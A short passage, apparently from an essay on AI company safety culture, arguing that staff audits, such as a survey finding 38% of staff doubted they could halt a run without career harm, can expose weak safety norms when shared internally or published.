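Monitoring can be useful even if the company's leaders do not care much about safety. Manheim sees some promise in using audits to make it common knowledge that safety is lacking. In the example above, 38% of staff did not agree that they could halt a run without harming their careers. Each of them may have thought they were unusually timid. If the company shares the result with all staff, they learn that many colleagues have the same doubt, and a manager can no longer dismiss one person's complaint as nerves. If it also publishes the result, with the response rate and the number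 of safety staff who left, researchers can take it into account when choosing between employers.
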